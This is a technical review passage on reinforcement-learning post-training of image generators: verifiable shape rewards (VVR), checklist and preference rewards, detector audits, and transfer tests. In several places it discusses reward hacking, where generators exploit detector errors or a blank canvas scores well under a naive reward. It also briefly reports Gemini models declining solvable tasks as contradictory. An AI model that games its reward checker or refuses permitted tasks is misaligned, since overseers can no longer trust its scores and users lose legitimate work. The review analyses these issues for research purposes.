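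An experiment in DualHeads may show the opposite effect. The method trains a small classifier to tell the generator's images from a pool of reference images, and rewards the generator for images that the classifier labels as references. When the pool came from Google's Nano Banana generator instead of SD3.5-M, the pictures became more photographic, with fuller scenes. Text accuracy stayed at 0.92, but the GenEval score fell from 0.90 to 0.73. Zhu, Tsonis and colleagues attribute the drop to a loss of accuracy, but some of it may come from the detector failing on richer pictures, as it did on Gemini's. Only human judges could tell how much.

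### What a better checker can cure

These findings combine three different faults. One is that the checker can misjudge the picture, as it did with the dining table and the slanted sign. A better detector or text reader fixes this, at least for a time. With a perfect reader, slanted and straight lettering would earn the same reward, and the KL penalty could preserve the base model's mix of both. But the checker needs new audits as generators change, and probably more often when it supplies the reward, because the generator then changes in response to the checker's mistakes.

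An image can also meet the checked requirement and still be bad. A flat drawing of two trains does contain two trains, so even a perfect detector would give it the maximum score, just as Grounding DINO usually gave intact and deformed objects the same score. Better detection can't fix this, so something else in the training objective has to protect image quality, such as the KL penalty, a second reward or the reference pool in DualHeads.

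Saturation comes from the prompts. If people already accept 95 percent of the images a generator makes from them, a better checker will show this but leave little to learn. The GRPO variants described earlier have GenEval scores of 0.95 to 0.97, and the differences of one or two points between them are much smaller than the errors Kamath and colleagues measured. Some of that error cancels when the variants share a base model, but one variant could still score higher only because its images suit the detector better.

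Harder prompts give the generator more to learn, but the best generators in the human study almost never met every requirement of GenEval 2's longest prompts. A pass-or-fail reward would therefore seldom provide a training signal on those prompts. Rewarding each requirement separately restores the signal but multiplies the number of answers the checker has to get right for every image.

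## Program-only checks and tests of transfer to new prompts

Human judges and better detectors can determine whether a picture is correct, but researchers need new kinds of prompts to test whether the generator has learned to count or has only learned to handle the kind it was trained on. A generator that can count should draw the right number of objects even when the type of object or the number never appeared in its training prompts.

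Liu and colleagues trained SD3.5-M on prompts with 60 of GenEval's 80 object classes and tested it on prompts with the other 20. They also tested it on prompts for five or six objects after training it on prompts for two to four.

| Test | SD3.5-M | After Flow-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 20 unseen object classes, overall | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| – counting | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| – position | 0.26 | 0.84 |
| – two colored objects | 0.47 | 0.77 |
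| five or six objects | 0.13 | 0.48 |

The overall score on unseen classes is close to the 0.95 that the model reached after training on all 80 classes. The result for larger numbers is weaker, since the model still fails more than half the time, and the gain may involve less learning than it seems to. If SD3.5-M had a 13 percent chance of success on each attempt at every such prompt, it would succeed at least once in five attempts about half the time. The trained model would then be about as likely to succeed with one image as the original is with five.

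T2I-CompBench++, an extended version of T2I-CompBench, uses objects and relations that differ a lot from GenEval's. Training on GenEval raised the model's score on its prompts about 2D positions from 0.285 to 0.545. The numeracy score rose from 0.593 to 0.675 and the score for 3D relations from 0.374 to 0.447, while the texture score fell slightly, from 0.734 to 0.724. So some of the counting skill transferred, whereas the GenEval-trained Janus-Pro in Ma and colleagues' plain GRPO run gained nothing on T2I-CompBench's number prompts.

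### Old successes and new ones

The theory left open whether training makes a generator's existing successes more frequent or teaches it arrangements it could not produce before. To distinguish these possibilities, *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?* compares 32 images per GenEval prompt from SD3.5-M with 32 from the released Flow-GRPO model. An image passes only if it contains exactly the requested number of each object. GenEval mostly tolerates extra objects, so this stricter rule lowers SD3.5-M's score from 0.64 to 0.51.

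| Prompt type | SD3.5-M, one try | SD3.5-M, best of 32 | Flow-GRPO, one try | Tries SD3.5-M needs to match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| single object | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 4 |
| two objects | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 10 |
| counting | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 8 |
| one colored object | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 5 |
| position | 0.16 | 0.69 | 0.94 | over 128 |
| two colored objects | 0.37 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 8 |

For counting, training mostly made the model succeed more often on prompts it could already solve. SD3.5-M already solves nearly all of these prompts within 32 tries, so there were few left for training to newly solve.

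On position prompts, however, SD3.5-M solves only 89 percent even with 128 tries per prompt, fewer than the trained model solves with one. With 32 tries per prompt, SD3.5-M never solved 31 of the 100 prompts. The trained model solves those 31 in 93 percent of its images, about as often as the rest. If training had only made occasional successes more frequent, the trained model should have solved these prompts less often than the others.

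Missing objects explain only part of the original failures. In a larger sample of 128 images for each of the 31 prompts, SD3.5-M drew both objects in 28 percent of images, but arranged them as requested in only 5 percent of those. The trained model arranged them correctly in 98 percent of the images that contained both objects.

Some of what the trained model learned is GenEval's particular definition of an arrangement. For "a dog right of a tie," SD3.5-M usually draws a dog wearing a tie. The detector found both objects in 30 of 32 such images and the requested arrangement in none. The trained model has learned to draw the two apart, which the prompt does ask for, but it puts them on a plain background in nearly the same composition every time.

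The same paper reports small training runs that show how the skill develops. One run used only position prompts, with objects from 60 classes. After 26,000 images, the pass rate had risen from 0.17 to about 0.25, whether or not the test prompt's objects had appeared in training. After 78,000 images, it was 0.53 for prompts whose objects had appeared in training and 0.40 for prompts in which both objects were new. The gap was wider on prompts that SD3.5-M had never solved, at 0.45 against 0.14. A further 17,000 images changed little.

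Memorizing prompts does not explain why the model does better with practiced objects. Nine of the 59 test prompts with practiced objects had never occurred in training, and the model solved them as often as the other 50. At this stage of training, the model seems to learn placement partly object by object. The gap probably narrows with more training, because Liu and colleagues' much longer run reached 0.84 on position with unseen classes. The small runs used one random seed each, so they give little evidence of how much the pattern varies.

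The detector that supplied the reward also produced all these results except the T2I-CompBench++ scores. Testing on new prompts alone therefore cannot show whether the generator has learned to exploit that detector's errors.

### Prompts and checkers from one scene

One way to remove the detector is to ask only for things that plain code can recognize. *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) does this with circles, squares and triangles in eight colors on a plain background. Its system, VVR, has 46 types of requirement, covering color and shape, counts, positions, relative sizes, and contact or enclosure.

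Random combinations of requirements would often be impossible. "A contains B," "B contains C" and "C contains A" are each fine alone, and any two of them can hold together, but not all three. The task generator therefore starts from the answer:

1. It creates a scene by giving each shape a color, a position and a size.
2. It lists every requirement that happens to be true of that scene.
3. It picks some of them, which the scene guarantees can hold together.
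4. It turns them into a prompt with fixed phrases, so the prompt and the checker contain the same requirements.

The program draws the scene and confirms that the checker accepts it. It then changes one requirement and confirms that the checker rejects the same drawing.

Each task also gets a complexity score. Color, shape and exact count each add 1 + log₂ n for a group of n objects, and most relations add 1 + log₂ N for the N objects they compare. For "three red circles to the left of two blue squares," the circles add 7.8, the squares 6 and the relation 3.3, for a total of about 17. Computing the score doesn't require a generator, and for 18 of 19 models it predicted failure better than the number of objects or requirements did.

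### From pixels to a reward

The checker estimates the background color from the edge of the image and marks the pixels in each color's range of hues. It joins neighboring pixels of the same color into regions, then classifies each region as a circle, square or triangle from measurements such as its width, height and convexity. Finally, it matches the regions to the groups in the prompt.

Simple comparisons do the rest. For "left of," the program subtracts the circles' average horizontal position from the squares' average and calls the difference δ. The requirement passes if δ is at least a margin m, and the partial credit is

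q = min(1, max(0, δ/m))

With a margin of 24 pixels, circles 18 pixels to the left of the squares fail but score 0.75. Circles level with the squares or to their right score 0. The partial credit therefore guides the generator only within those 24 pixels, and a group in which every image has the circles far to the right provides no signal about which way to move them. Because the rule compares average positions, an image can pass even if one circle is on the wrong side of the squares. A separate check covers prompts that require all the circles to be to the left of all the squares.

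For the benchmark, called VVRBench, an image succeeds only if every requirement passes, including the one against extra objects. Training uses a dense reward. For a task with a relation it is

r = ψ · (0.55·objects + 0.15·relations + 0.15·forbidden + 0.10·extra + 0.05·background)

where each term is a partial score between 0 and 1. The objects term combines count, shape, layout and size, with count weighing most. "Forbidden" scores the absence of excluded content and "extra" the absence of unmatched shapes. The factor ψ is a penalty:

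ψ = (0.10 + 0.90·count) · (0.25 + 0.75·relations) · (1 − extra objects/requested objects) · forbidden

The penalty matters because a blank canvas satisfies several requirements. It has the right background and nothing forbidden or superfluous. If missing objects earn nothing, the rewards for the example prompt are:

| Image | Weighted sum | ψ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| everything correct | 1 | 1 | 1 |
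| two circles in place of three | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| right objects, circles on the right | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| blank background | 0.30 | 0.025 | 0.01 |

Flow-GRPO's released code ranks such mistakes differently. It gives an image 0.75 if both objects are present but wrongly arranged, and 1/3 if an object is missing or doubled.

Li and colleagues added the penalty ψ so that the generator could not earn reward by meeting one easy requirement while failing the others. They justify it by citing earlier studies of reward hacking, including Hong and colleagues', rather than a comparison run without the penalty. Still, the blank canvas example shows that even a program that measures every requirement perfectly can combine the measurements in a way that rewards the wrong picture.

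The checker's perception is also imperfect. A program can measure a file's size exactly, but the boundary between purple and pink depends on human judgment. Li and colleagues used 3,947 human decisions to set such boundaries. In an audit of images from four generators, the checker matched 89.4 percent of 508 human labels, each about a single requirement. Agreement rose to 94.7 percent after they adjusted the thresholds using the same audit, so the higher figure is probably somewhat optimistic for new images. Two of the four generators had trained on earlier versions of the reward, so the audit includes some images from models that could have learned to exploit the checker. The human studies of GenEval's detector included no images from models trained against that detector.

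The checker probably makes most of its errors on malformed pictures. GPT-Image-2, an OpenAI model, passes 98 percent of the tasks in the two lower complexity ranges, so the checker can't be rejecting many clean drawings. GenEval's detector, by contrast, rejected about a quarter of Gemini's images, while people rejected 7 percent.

### Training on easy and hard scenes

Li and colleagues trained SD3.5-M with Flow-GRPO and a KL penalty of β = 0.04, using 2.3 million generated images per run. One run used easy tasks, with a complexity of at most 20 and at most one requirement beyond the color, shape and count of each group. Another used tasks that matched the whole range of VVRBench. The benchmark's 10,000 tasks fall into five complexity ranges of about equal size. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, with three untuned models for scale:

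| Model | All | 3–16 | 16–21 | 21–26 | 26–31 | 31–48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5-M | 2.8 | 12.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| trained on easy tasks | 28.3 | 67.7 | 45.5 | 17.5 | 8.4 | 1.4 |
| trained on the full range | 46.6 | 67.7 | 59.2 | 45.6 | 38.4 | 21.8 |
| FLUX.2-dev | 19.2 | 49.9 | 24.3 | 12.4 | 5.9 | 2.2 |
| GPT-Image-1-mini | 26.4 | 74.1 | 36.8 | 12.5 | 4.7 | 2.4 |
| GPT-Image-2 | 86.9 | 97.7 | 98.2 | 91.0 | 81.8 | 65.7 |

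FLUX.2-dev is the best of the ten open models tested without such training. The tuned SD3.5-M beats it in both runs but remains far behind GPT-Image-2.

The model trained on easy tasks improved even in the three upper ranges, where every task is more complex than anything in its training. On those tasks, it closed 79 percent of the gap between SD3.5-M and the full-range model in the average partial score for counts, and 64 percent for relations. It closed less of the gap in how often every count in an image was right (55 percent) or every relation was right (46 percent). Li and colleagues conclude that easy tasks teach the model to meet single requirements reliably and that large scenes teach it to combine them.

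However, these results could arise without a separate skill of combining requirements. Suppose a scene has ten requirements, and the original model gets each right 70 percent of the time, the easy-trained model 95 percent and the full-range model 98 percent. Easy training has then closed 89 percent of the gap for single requirements. If mistakes are independent, the chances of getting all ten right are 3, 60 and 82 percent, so easy training has closed only 72 percent of the gap for whole scenes. Small differences in reliability compound as requirements are added, as they did on GenEval 2's long prompts. Under either explanation, the practical advice is to include hard scenes in training.

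A second benchmark, VVRBench-Challenge, has 720 tasks with complexities from 45 to 80. The strongest model, OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst from September 2026, solves 21.4 percent. GPT-Image-2 solves 10.3 percent, and none of the four Gemini models exceeds 7.4 percent. Across all seven models tested, single colors and shapes rarely cause failures. The models draw equal numbers of two kinds of object in only 31 percent of the cases that require it, and they add unrequested objects in more than half of the tasks.

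The Gemini models sometimes declined a task as contradictory, although every task has a solution. One such task required nine squares to be in the same column but not all in the same row.

### From shapes to ordinary prompts

Drawing colored shapes has little use in itself, so the more important test uses prompts about real things. Li and colleagues compared the tuned models on a wide set of benchmarks. In the table, "GenEval2" refers to training on the Soft-TIFA judge, and "five rewards" refers to training on GenEval, GenEval 2, OCR, PickScore and UnifiedReward combined.

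| Training | GenEval | GenEval 2 | Text accuracy | HPS v2.1 | Aesthetic | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (SD3.5-M) | 0.616 | 0.237 | 0.476 | 0.300 | 5.517 | 0.929 |
| easy shapes | 0.729 | 0.268 | 0.587 | 0.294 | 5.483 | 1.114 |
| full-range shapes | 0.709 | 0.360 | 0.536 | 0.291 | 5.472 | 1.109 |
| GenEval2 | 0.688 | 0.454 | 0.501 | 0.297 | 5.523 | 1.110 |
| GenEval2 + easy shapes | 0.718 | 0.478 | 0.532 | 0.302 | 5.533 | 1.155 |
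| OCR | 0.625 | 0.225 | 0.962 | 0.290 | 5.477 | 0.994 |
| OCR + easy shapes | 0.678 | 0.252 | 0.941 | 0.290 | 5.488 | 1.087 |
| five rewards | 0.739 | 0.342 | 0.856 | 0.294 | 5.510 | 1.125 |
| five rewards + easy shapes | 0.751 | 0.383 | 0.826 | 0.300 | 5.541 | 1.152 |

Training on easy shapes raised the GenEval score by 0.113, about a third of what Flow-GRPO gains by training on GenEval directly. The shape training used no object detector, and its prompts named no real objects. The gain is therefore hard to explain as exploitation of GenEval's detector, although a plainer style could still have made objects easier to detect. The shape-trained model also beat the one trained on GenEval 2, whose prompts do name real objects. It led by 0.150 on position and 0.103 on counting, the skills that the shapes exercise.

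Full-range shapes improved GenEval 2 results more than easy shapes did (0.360 against 0.268), but improved GenEval results slightly less. This fits the results on VVRBench, because GenEval 2's prompts combine up to ten requirements, while GenEval's are short. But the GenEval 2 test used only 80 prompts, so the smaller differences in that column could be due to chance.

Text accuracy rose from 0.476 to 0.587, which is odd because the training images contained no letters. The model may have become better at following prompts in general, or its pictures may have become plainer, with letters that the text reader recognizes more easily, as in the OCR-trained models that Wang, Chen and colleagues examined. Having people read the signs could settle which explanation is right.

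A human study gives some evidence that does not depend on automatic checkers. Three annotators saw pairs of images without knowing which model had made them and chose the one they preferred for the prompt. On 160 prompts from outside VVR, they preferred the model trained on easy shapes to SD3.5-M 71.6 percent of the time, counting ties as half. The rate was 75 percent on DrawBench, 70 percent on the text prompts and 63 percent on GenEval. Training on shapes evidently did more than raise test scores, but the annotators judged the pictures as a whole, so their choices do not show how much better the model counts.

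The style got slightly worse. HPS v2.1 fell from 0.300 to 0.294, and the aesthetic score fell from 5.517 to 5.483. For one DrawBench prompt, the model drew a vase as a flat shape with no shading.

The checker probably contributes to this. It can accept texture, and it passed a crayon drawing of a triangle under uneven light. But when a circle faded from purple to pink, the color mask covered only the upper part, which the program rated as closer to a triangle. Uniform color is therefore safer for a generator trained on this reward. The training prompts also describe only plain shapes on plain backgrounds, and the shared network can carry that look over to a vase. If training conditioned each prompt separately on its own check, we would expect no such effect.

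Removing the learned detector thus removes its errors but does not protect style any better. Variety may also be unprotected, since the benchmarks rate images one at a time. Passaro and colleagues found that training on a check can halve variety while ImageReward scores rise.

### Mixing shapes with other rewards

Li and colleagues also mixed the easy shape tasks into runs that used other rewards. The total number of prompts stayed the same, and each prompt kept its own scorer. Replacing half of the GenEval 2 prompts with shape tasks raised all ten measures outside VVR, including GenEval 2, which rose from 0.454 to 0.478. Several of these gains are tiny. Of the five measures with confidence intervals, only HPS v2.1 and ImageReward clearly improved.

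This mixture also restored the shading on the vase, and its HPS v2.1 and aesthetic scores slightly exceed the original model's. Neither reward in the mixture measures beauty, but GenEval 2's prompts mention materials such as glass and metal, so training on them may help preserve realistic surfaces.

On the 160 ordinary prompts, annotators preferred the mixture to training on GenEval 2 alone 58.6 percent of the time (95 percent interval, 52.6 to 64.6). This advantage is modest, and much smaller than the mixture's advantage over the untrained model.

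In the other two mixtures, adding shape prompts left fewer prompts for text rendering, which shapes do not teach. Text accuracy fell from 0.962 to 0.941 when shapes replaced half of the text prompts, and from 0.856 to 0.826 when shapes were added to the five rewards. Most other scores rose. Li and colleagues attribute the losses to the smaller number of text prompts, which seems likely because the five-reward run without shapes had already lost text accuracy in the same way.

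Li and colleagues divide the advantages by the standard deviation of the whole batch, not of each group as basic GRPO does. Groups of images with nearly equal scores then have little influence on training, but so should any reward with a narrow range. PickScore values vary much less than those of a check that runs from 0 to 1, so the five rewards probably did not have equal influence even though they had equal numbers of prompts.

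### Other tasks and stronger generators

All VVR training used one base model and one algorithm. For benchmarks outside VVR, the comparisons of automatic scores with the untrained model have no confidence intervals. Two other projects extend parts of the approach.

In *VBVR-Pro*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 300 kinds of visual puzzle, such as mazes and block rotations, mainly to test generators of video and image sequences. Their scorers find colors and outlines with conventional code, though some also use a text reader. When comparing videos, the scorers agreed with individual human votes just over 60 percent of the time, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a general-purpose judge, agreed 54 percent of the time. Disagreement among people limits the possible agreement to about 77 percent. The general-purpose judges also changed their scores 55 to 93 percent of the time when shown the same video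 again.

Xu and colleagues trained nine generators on solved puzzles, using supervised training rather than GRPO. Scores rose by an average of 0.40 on the kinds of puzzle used in training and 0.18 on kinds left out of it, which again shows partial transfer.

In *CAST*, Yu and Lu (2026) used two much stronger base models, FLUX.2-dev and Qwen-Image-2512. They also started from a structured scene and derived the prompt from it, but their scenes contain real objects, so a vision-language model has to check each requirement. They argue that PickScore no longer helps such generators because nearly all their images score close to the maximum. However, GRPO would rescale small differences, so a narrow range of scores does not by itself remove the training signal. Stronger evidence against PickScore is that it ranked two images of the same prompt in the same order as GenEval 2's judge only 53 to 57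 percent of the time, barely above chance.

CAST gives each requirement its own advantage and applies it mainly to the part of the image where the judge looked for that requirement. On the GenEval 2 prompts that the base models still failed, CAST improved results about two to three times as much as Flow-GRPO with a single combined score. The training reward follows the same scoring procedure as the benchmark, so some of the gain could again be adaptation to the judge. Training FLUX.2-dev on VVR's shapes and testing it on these GenEval 2 prompts would avoid that overlap. The model already solves 19 percent of VVRBench, which should give GRPO plenty of successes to reinforce.

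## Reports from larger training runs that mix checks and learned scores

Users of image generators want pictures that are both correct and attractive, but most experiments so far rewarded mainly one or the other. Several developers of large generators now train on both kinds of reward. Their reports show what still works with bigger models and real users, though the developers rarely test one change at a time.

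### Rewards that developers disclose

The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes supervised fine-tuning, then large-scale DPO on images that annotators had picked as best and worst, then a small round of GRPO. It gives Flow-GRPO's equations in full but identifies the reward only as "the reward model," so readers can't tell whether it included a check. The model's GenEval score rose from 0.87 to 0.91 after DPO and GRPO together, with the largest gain on position prompts, from 0.76 to 0.87. The report gives no score between the two steps, so GRPO's share of the gain is unknown. Kamath and colleagues found that the GenEval detector scored Qwen-Image 11 points lower than people did, so some of the four-point gain could come from the model drawing objects that are easier to detect.

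Tencent's *HunyuanImage 3.0 Technical Report* (2025) describes rewards for attractive style and lighting, few distortions, and a good match to the prompt. The reward models are proprietary, so nobody outside the company can repeat the training run with the same rewards. The algorithm is a variant of GRPO that adds noise in only some of the sampling steps. *MixGRPO* (2025), which introduced the variant, reports that training stayed stable on this 80-billion-parameter generator with 512 GPUs.

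Developers single out text more often than any other requirement. The *Ovis-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes a DPO stage with general prompts, followed by a GRPO stage that used only prompts for posters, product labels and other lettering in Chinese and English. More recent reports name an OCR reward and combine it with learned scorers. *Unified Multimodal Autoregressive Modeling with Shared Context-Visual Tokenizer is Key to Unification* (2026) uses HPS v2, UnifiedReward, an OCR reward and Flow-GRPO's object detector as rewards. It trains for 500 steps on small images and 100 steps on larger ones for long text, with a KL penalty of β = 0.01.

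Other developers use different rewards for different prompts. In *Mage-Flow* (2026), each prompt's label determines which single evaluator scores its images, for text, looks or meaning. The text evaluator gives full credit even when extra words surround the requested ones, whereas Flow-GRPO's published formula penalizes extra words. *SenseNova-U1.5* (2026) starts with the OCR reward alone, then alternates between text prompts, which keep that reward, and other prompts scored by HPSv3++, a later relative of HPS v2. Separating the rewards avoids having to put spelling and beauty on one scale, but the reward for a text prompt then doesn't favor an attractive sign. Anything that keeps signs attractive has to carry over from the other prompts through the shared network. The shape experiments suggest that this can happen, since mixing in GenEval 2 prompts restored the shading on a vase.

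### One reward or four

*Flow-DPPO* shows more directly the effect of adding learned scorers to a correctness reward. It compares training with GenEval 2 as the only reward to training with GenEval 2, CLIP, PickScore and HPS v2 weighted equally. All runs used prompts built from GenEval 2's templates. The last column gives PickScore on a separate set of ordinary prompts.

| Generator and method | Rewards | GenEval 2 | PickScore | HPS v2 | PickScore, other prompts |
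|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5-M | none | 12.4 | 21.00 | 0.213 | 19.99 |
| Flow-GRPO | GenEval 2 | 56.6 | 21.21 | 0.219 | 19.33 |
| Flow-DPPO | GenEval 2 | 78.9 | 22.06 | 0.263 | 20.45 |
| Flow-GRPO | all four | 39.9 | 25.09 | 0.399 | 22.07 |
| Flow-DPPO | all four | 48.1 | 25.63 | 0.409 | 22.58 |
| FLUX.2-klein | none | 25.4 | 20.92 | 0.228 | 20.05 |
| Flow-GRPO | GenEval 2 | 84.5 | 21.82 | 0.276 | 20.84 |
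| Flow-DPPO | GenEval 2 | 85.1 | 22.22 | 0.294 | 21.27 |
| Flow-GRPO | all four | 46.8 | 25.61 | 0.412 | 22.62 |
| Flow-DPPO | all four | 57.7 | 25.76 | 0.418 | 22.90 |

On FLUX.2-klein, a 9-billion-parameter generator, adding CLIP, PickScore and HPS v2 to the reward raised PickScore by more than 3.5 points but lowered the GenEval 2 score by between 27 and 38 points. The equal weighting of the four rewards probably explains much of this. The three added scorers are all versions of the same network, so closely related scorers made up three quarters of the reward. A heavier weight on GenEval 2 would presumably give a different trade-off.

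The high GenEval 2 scores also warrant some caution. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image scores 44.6 on this benchmark, and it is hard to believe that a much weaker model learned to follow prompts twice as well. The same scoring procedure produced both the reward and the grade, and no human judges checked the result.

Training on GenEval 2 alone usually raised PickScore and HPS v2, and did not lower them much when it didn't. The main FLUX.2-klein runs sampled without guidance, so part of that rise may only make up for the missing guidance. FLUX.1-dev started with higher preference scores. Training it only on GenEval 2 with Flow-GRPO raised its score on that benchmark from 23.3 to 87.8 and lowered its PickScore from 23.26 to 23.03.

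Flow-DPPO changes the limit on how far one batch can move the generator. Flow-GRPO limits the probability ratio ρ, which depends partly on the random draw. In the one-pixel example, a draw of 0.55 gave a ratio of 1.05. A draw of 0.13, equally far below the old center, would have given 0.95 for the same update. The KL divergence between the old and new bell curves is 0.0016 in both cases, so Flow-DPPO uses the divergence instead. It blocks the update for a step only if the divergence is already above a threshold and the ratio indicates that the update would increase it.

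With all four rewards, this improved GenEval 2, PickScore and HPS v2 scores for both generators, and both stayed closer to their original versions. The better algorithm reduced the drawbacks of mixing rewards but did not remove them.

### From a prompt to a checklist

Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, describe the most detailed recipe for combining checks and learned scores. Most of them work at Arena, whose website lets people vote between images from two unnamed models. They used 10,000 prompts from the site's users to train FLUX.2-dev, which has 32 billion parameters, and Ideogram 4, the highest-ranked open generator on the site.

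The preference reward is a model trained on about 5 million of these votes, with the same formula as PickScore. Some runs use PickScore itself for comparison.

For correctness, a language model turns each prompt into yes-or-no questions, 18 on average. One user asked for a coloring page with a symmetrical mandala made of moons, tiny skulls, cassettes and keys. The 16 questions for this prompt include whether there are skulls, whether they are tiny, and whether they are part of the mandala. A vision-language model, Qwen3.6-27B, answers the questions for each image, and the reward is the fraction answered yes. If there are no skulls, the program marks the two follow-up questions as failed without asking them, so an otherwise perfect page scores 13/16, or 0.81.

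This list rewards only what is present, so a generator can satisfy it by adding objects. One prompt asked for toys to appear only as shapes in the steam from a cup of tea, and the trained model also put a solid wooden horse on the table. A second checklist therefore covers what should be absent, such as anything on a plain white background. It applies only to the 31 percent of prompts that a language model classified as strict. A prompt like "cat in red moccasins" leaves the rest of the scene open, so extra objects do no harm.

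After a first round of training, Ban and colleagues examined 205 images that had lost to the original model's. They found two recurring faults: garbled text that nobody had requested, and a photographic look where the prompt asked for another style, such as a storybook illustration. They added a detector for each. The text detector uses only the image itself, while the style detector compares it with the original model's image for the same prompt, because it is difficult to judge from one image whether it looks too photographic.

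### How the rewards combine

The program standardizes the preference score and the two checklist scores separately, using the mean and standard deviation of the whole batch of 1,152 images. It then adds them with equal weights:

R = z_pref − v·max(z_pref, 0) + z_present + g·z_absent

Here each z is a standardized score, g is 1 for strict prompts and 0 for others, and v is 1 if a detector finds a fault that matters for the prompt. On an open prompt, an image with a preference score of +1.5 and a checklist score of +0.5 gets a reward of 2.0, or 0.5 if it contains garbled text. A preference score of −1 would stay at −1 with or without the garbled text. The detectors can therefore cancel a reward but never add one, so the generator can't gain by making images whose only merit is avoiding faults.

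As in the shape experiments, each image's advantage is its total R minus the group's mean, divided by the standard deviation of the batch. The update comes from DiffusionNFT.

The table shows the percentage of the time that two automatic judges, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.4, preferred the trained FLUX.2-dev to the original. The first two columns of results come from runs with the Arena scorer and the last two from runs with PickScore. The checklist-only run used neither scorer, so the same results appear in both pairs of columns.

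| Rewards | Arena, Gemini | Arena, GPT | PickScore, Gemini | PickScore, GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| preference only | 51 | 42 | 46 | 52 |
| presence checklist only | 37 | 37 | 37 | 37 |
| both | 59 | 56 | 58 | 54 |
| with absence checklist | 64 | 56 | 58 | 61 |
| with detectors as well | 63 | 57 | 57 | 58 |
| average of the last two models | 66 | 57 | 63 | 62 |

Neither kind of reward reliably improved the generator by itself. Training on preference alone made the images follow the prompt less and less closely, while training on the checklist alone made them lose detail. Training on both beat the original model under both judges and with both scorers, which is good evidence that each reward supplies something the other lacks.

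The evidence for the other parts is weaker. The absence checklist clearly helped in only two of the four columns. Applying it to every prompt gave win rates of 60, 56, 52 and 50 percent, so restricting it to strict prompts seems worthwhile. Adding the detectors raised the win rate by less than one point in one column and lowered it in the other three, though the model trained with them won more often because of clean text. Rewarding images for passing the detectors, instead of using them as vetoes, gave much lower win rates of 53, 47, 42 and 41 percent.

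Every figure is somewhat inflated, because Ban and colleagues chose the best of five saved models using the same prompts on which they report results. On 791 prompts from another benchmark, the model trained on preference and the presence checklist won 56 percent of comparisons. Adding the absence checklist raised this by less than one percentage point, and the averaged model reached 60 percent. All runs used a single random seed.

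Ban and colleagues tried a more familiar mixture, following a published DiffusionNFT recipe that uses PickScore, HPS v2 and CLIP for most of training and the GenEval and OCR rewards in one stage each. The trained model beat the original FLUX.2-dev in only 29 percent of comparisons judged by Gemini and 40 percent of those judged by GPT. On SD3.5-M, however, DiffusionNFT with a similar mixture had the highest ImageReward in Passaro and colleagues' comparison. Evidently a recipe can damage a strong generator even if it improves a weak one's scores.

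### Votes from real users

The best evidence for the recipe comes from votes on Arena's site, where users didn't know which model made each image. FLUX.2-dev rose from 1133 to 1202 points on the site's rating scale. Under the usual Elo formula, a 69-point lead means winning about 60 percent of comparisons. Ideogram 4 rose from 1204 to 1224, a 20-point gain that corresponds to winning 53 percent and is not far outside the margin of error.

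These voters come from the same population whose choices trained the scorer, and the company that runs the site also developed the recipe. The votes therefore show that the recipe meets its goal of pleasing Arena's users, but they don't measure variety.

Ideogram 4 is known for rendering text well, but training damaged this ability, so Ban and colleagues added an OCR reward to all their reported runs on that model. The reward gives half its credit for an exact match and the rest for near matches and correctly spelled words. Even with this reward, training on the Arena scorer without the checklists won only 27 percent of comparisons with Gemini as the judge, while the full recipe won 55 percent. They report no run without the OCR reward, so its contribution is unclear.

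Training the scorer on more votes also helped. The trained FLUX.2-dev won 54 percent of comparisons when the scorer was trained on 10,000 votes, 61 percent with 100,000, and 64 percent with the full set. Going from 100,000 votes to the full set, which is more than 50 times as large, raised the win rate by three points, consistent with the slow growth that the theory predicts.

### Is a learned answer a check?

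The checklist rewards are hard to classify as either checks or learned scorers. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) offer a clearer case in *Visual Jev Rewards* because they trained a network only to answer checklist questions. Their task is to place people and objects from reference photographs in a new scene. GPT-5.4 writes about eight questions per task before training begins. The answer to "Is the reference person holding the reference dog?" counts as yes only if the person, the dog and the holding are all correct, so a picture of the right person holding the wrong dog fails even if the right dog stands nearby.

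The network is a version of Qwen3.5-4B trained on 2,477 labeled answers. For each question, it computes the probability of "yes" relative to "no", as ArtifactReward does. The reward is the average of these probabilities over all questions, and the network stays fixed while the generator trains.

This reward is a check in terms of what it measures, because each question has a right answer that doesn't depend on taste. In GRPO, however, it behaves like a learned scorer. As with Soft-TIFA, the probabilities almost never tie, so they still provide a training signal after every image meets the requirements.

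Averaging also lets high scores on some requirements make up for failing a crucial one, as Li, Wu and colleagues acknowledge. An image with the wrong dog might get 0.05 on the question about the dog and 0.95 on the other seven. Its average of 0.84 would beat an image that gets 0.8 on all eight, even though the second image probably meets every requirement.

The network's balanced accuracy on test questions was 95 percent, but its average score agreed with human preferences between two images only 63 percent of the time. A 27-billion-parameter model that gave each image an overall score agreed 60 percent of the time, and the sample was too small to show which agreed more often. Part of the drop from 95 percent comes from combining eight answers per image, since all eight are right for only 66 percent of images if errors are independent. The top-ranked image had a severe identity error in 48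 percent of tasks under the new reward and 45 percent under the overall score.

The two rewards also gave similar results in training. After 30 GRPO updates on 200 tasks, a combined score for quality, instruction following and likeness rose from 41.8 to 52.5 with the question-based reward, and to 51.8 when the larger model rated each image directly for instruction following and likeness. Each result comes from a single run. GPT-5.4 wrote the questions, labeled answers for the network and graded the final images, so all three stages may share its mistakes. The experiment shows that a small question-answering network can provide the reward for training a generator, but not that separate questions work better than direct ratings.

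### Anchoring the generator to data

*Data-regularized Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models at Scale* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) changes the penalty to prevent exploitation, as an alternative to improving the reward. Researchers at Nvidia and several universities developed the method, DDRL, and tested it mainly on video, with over a million GPU hours and ten thousand human votes.

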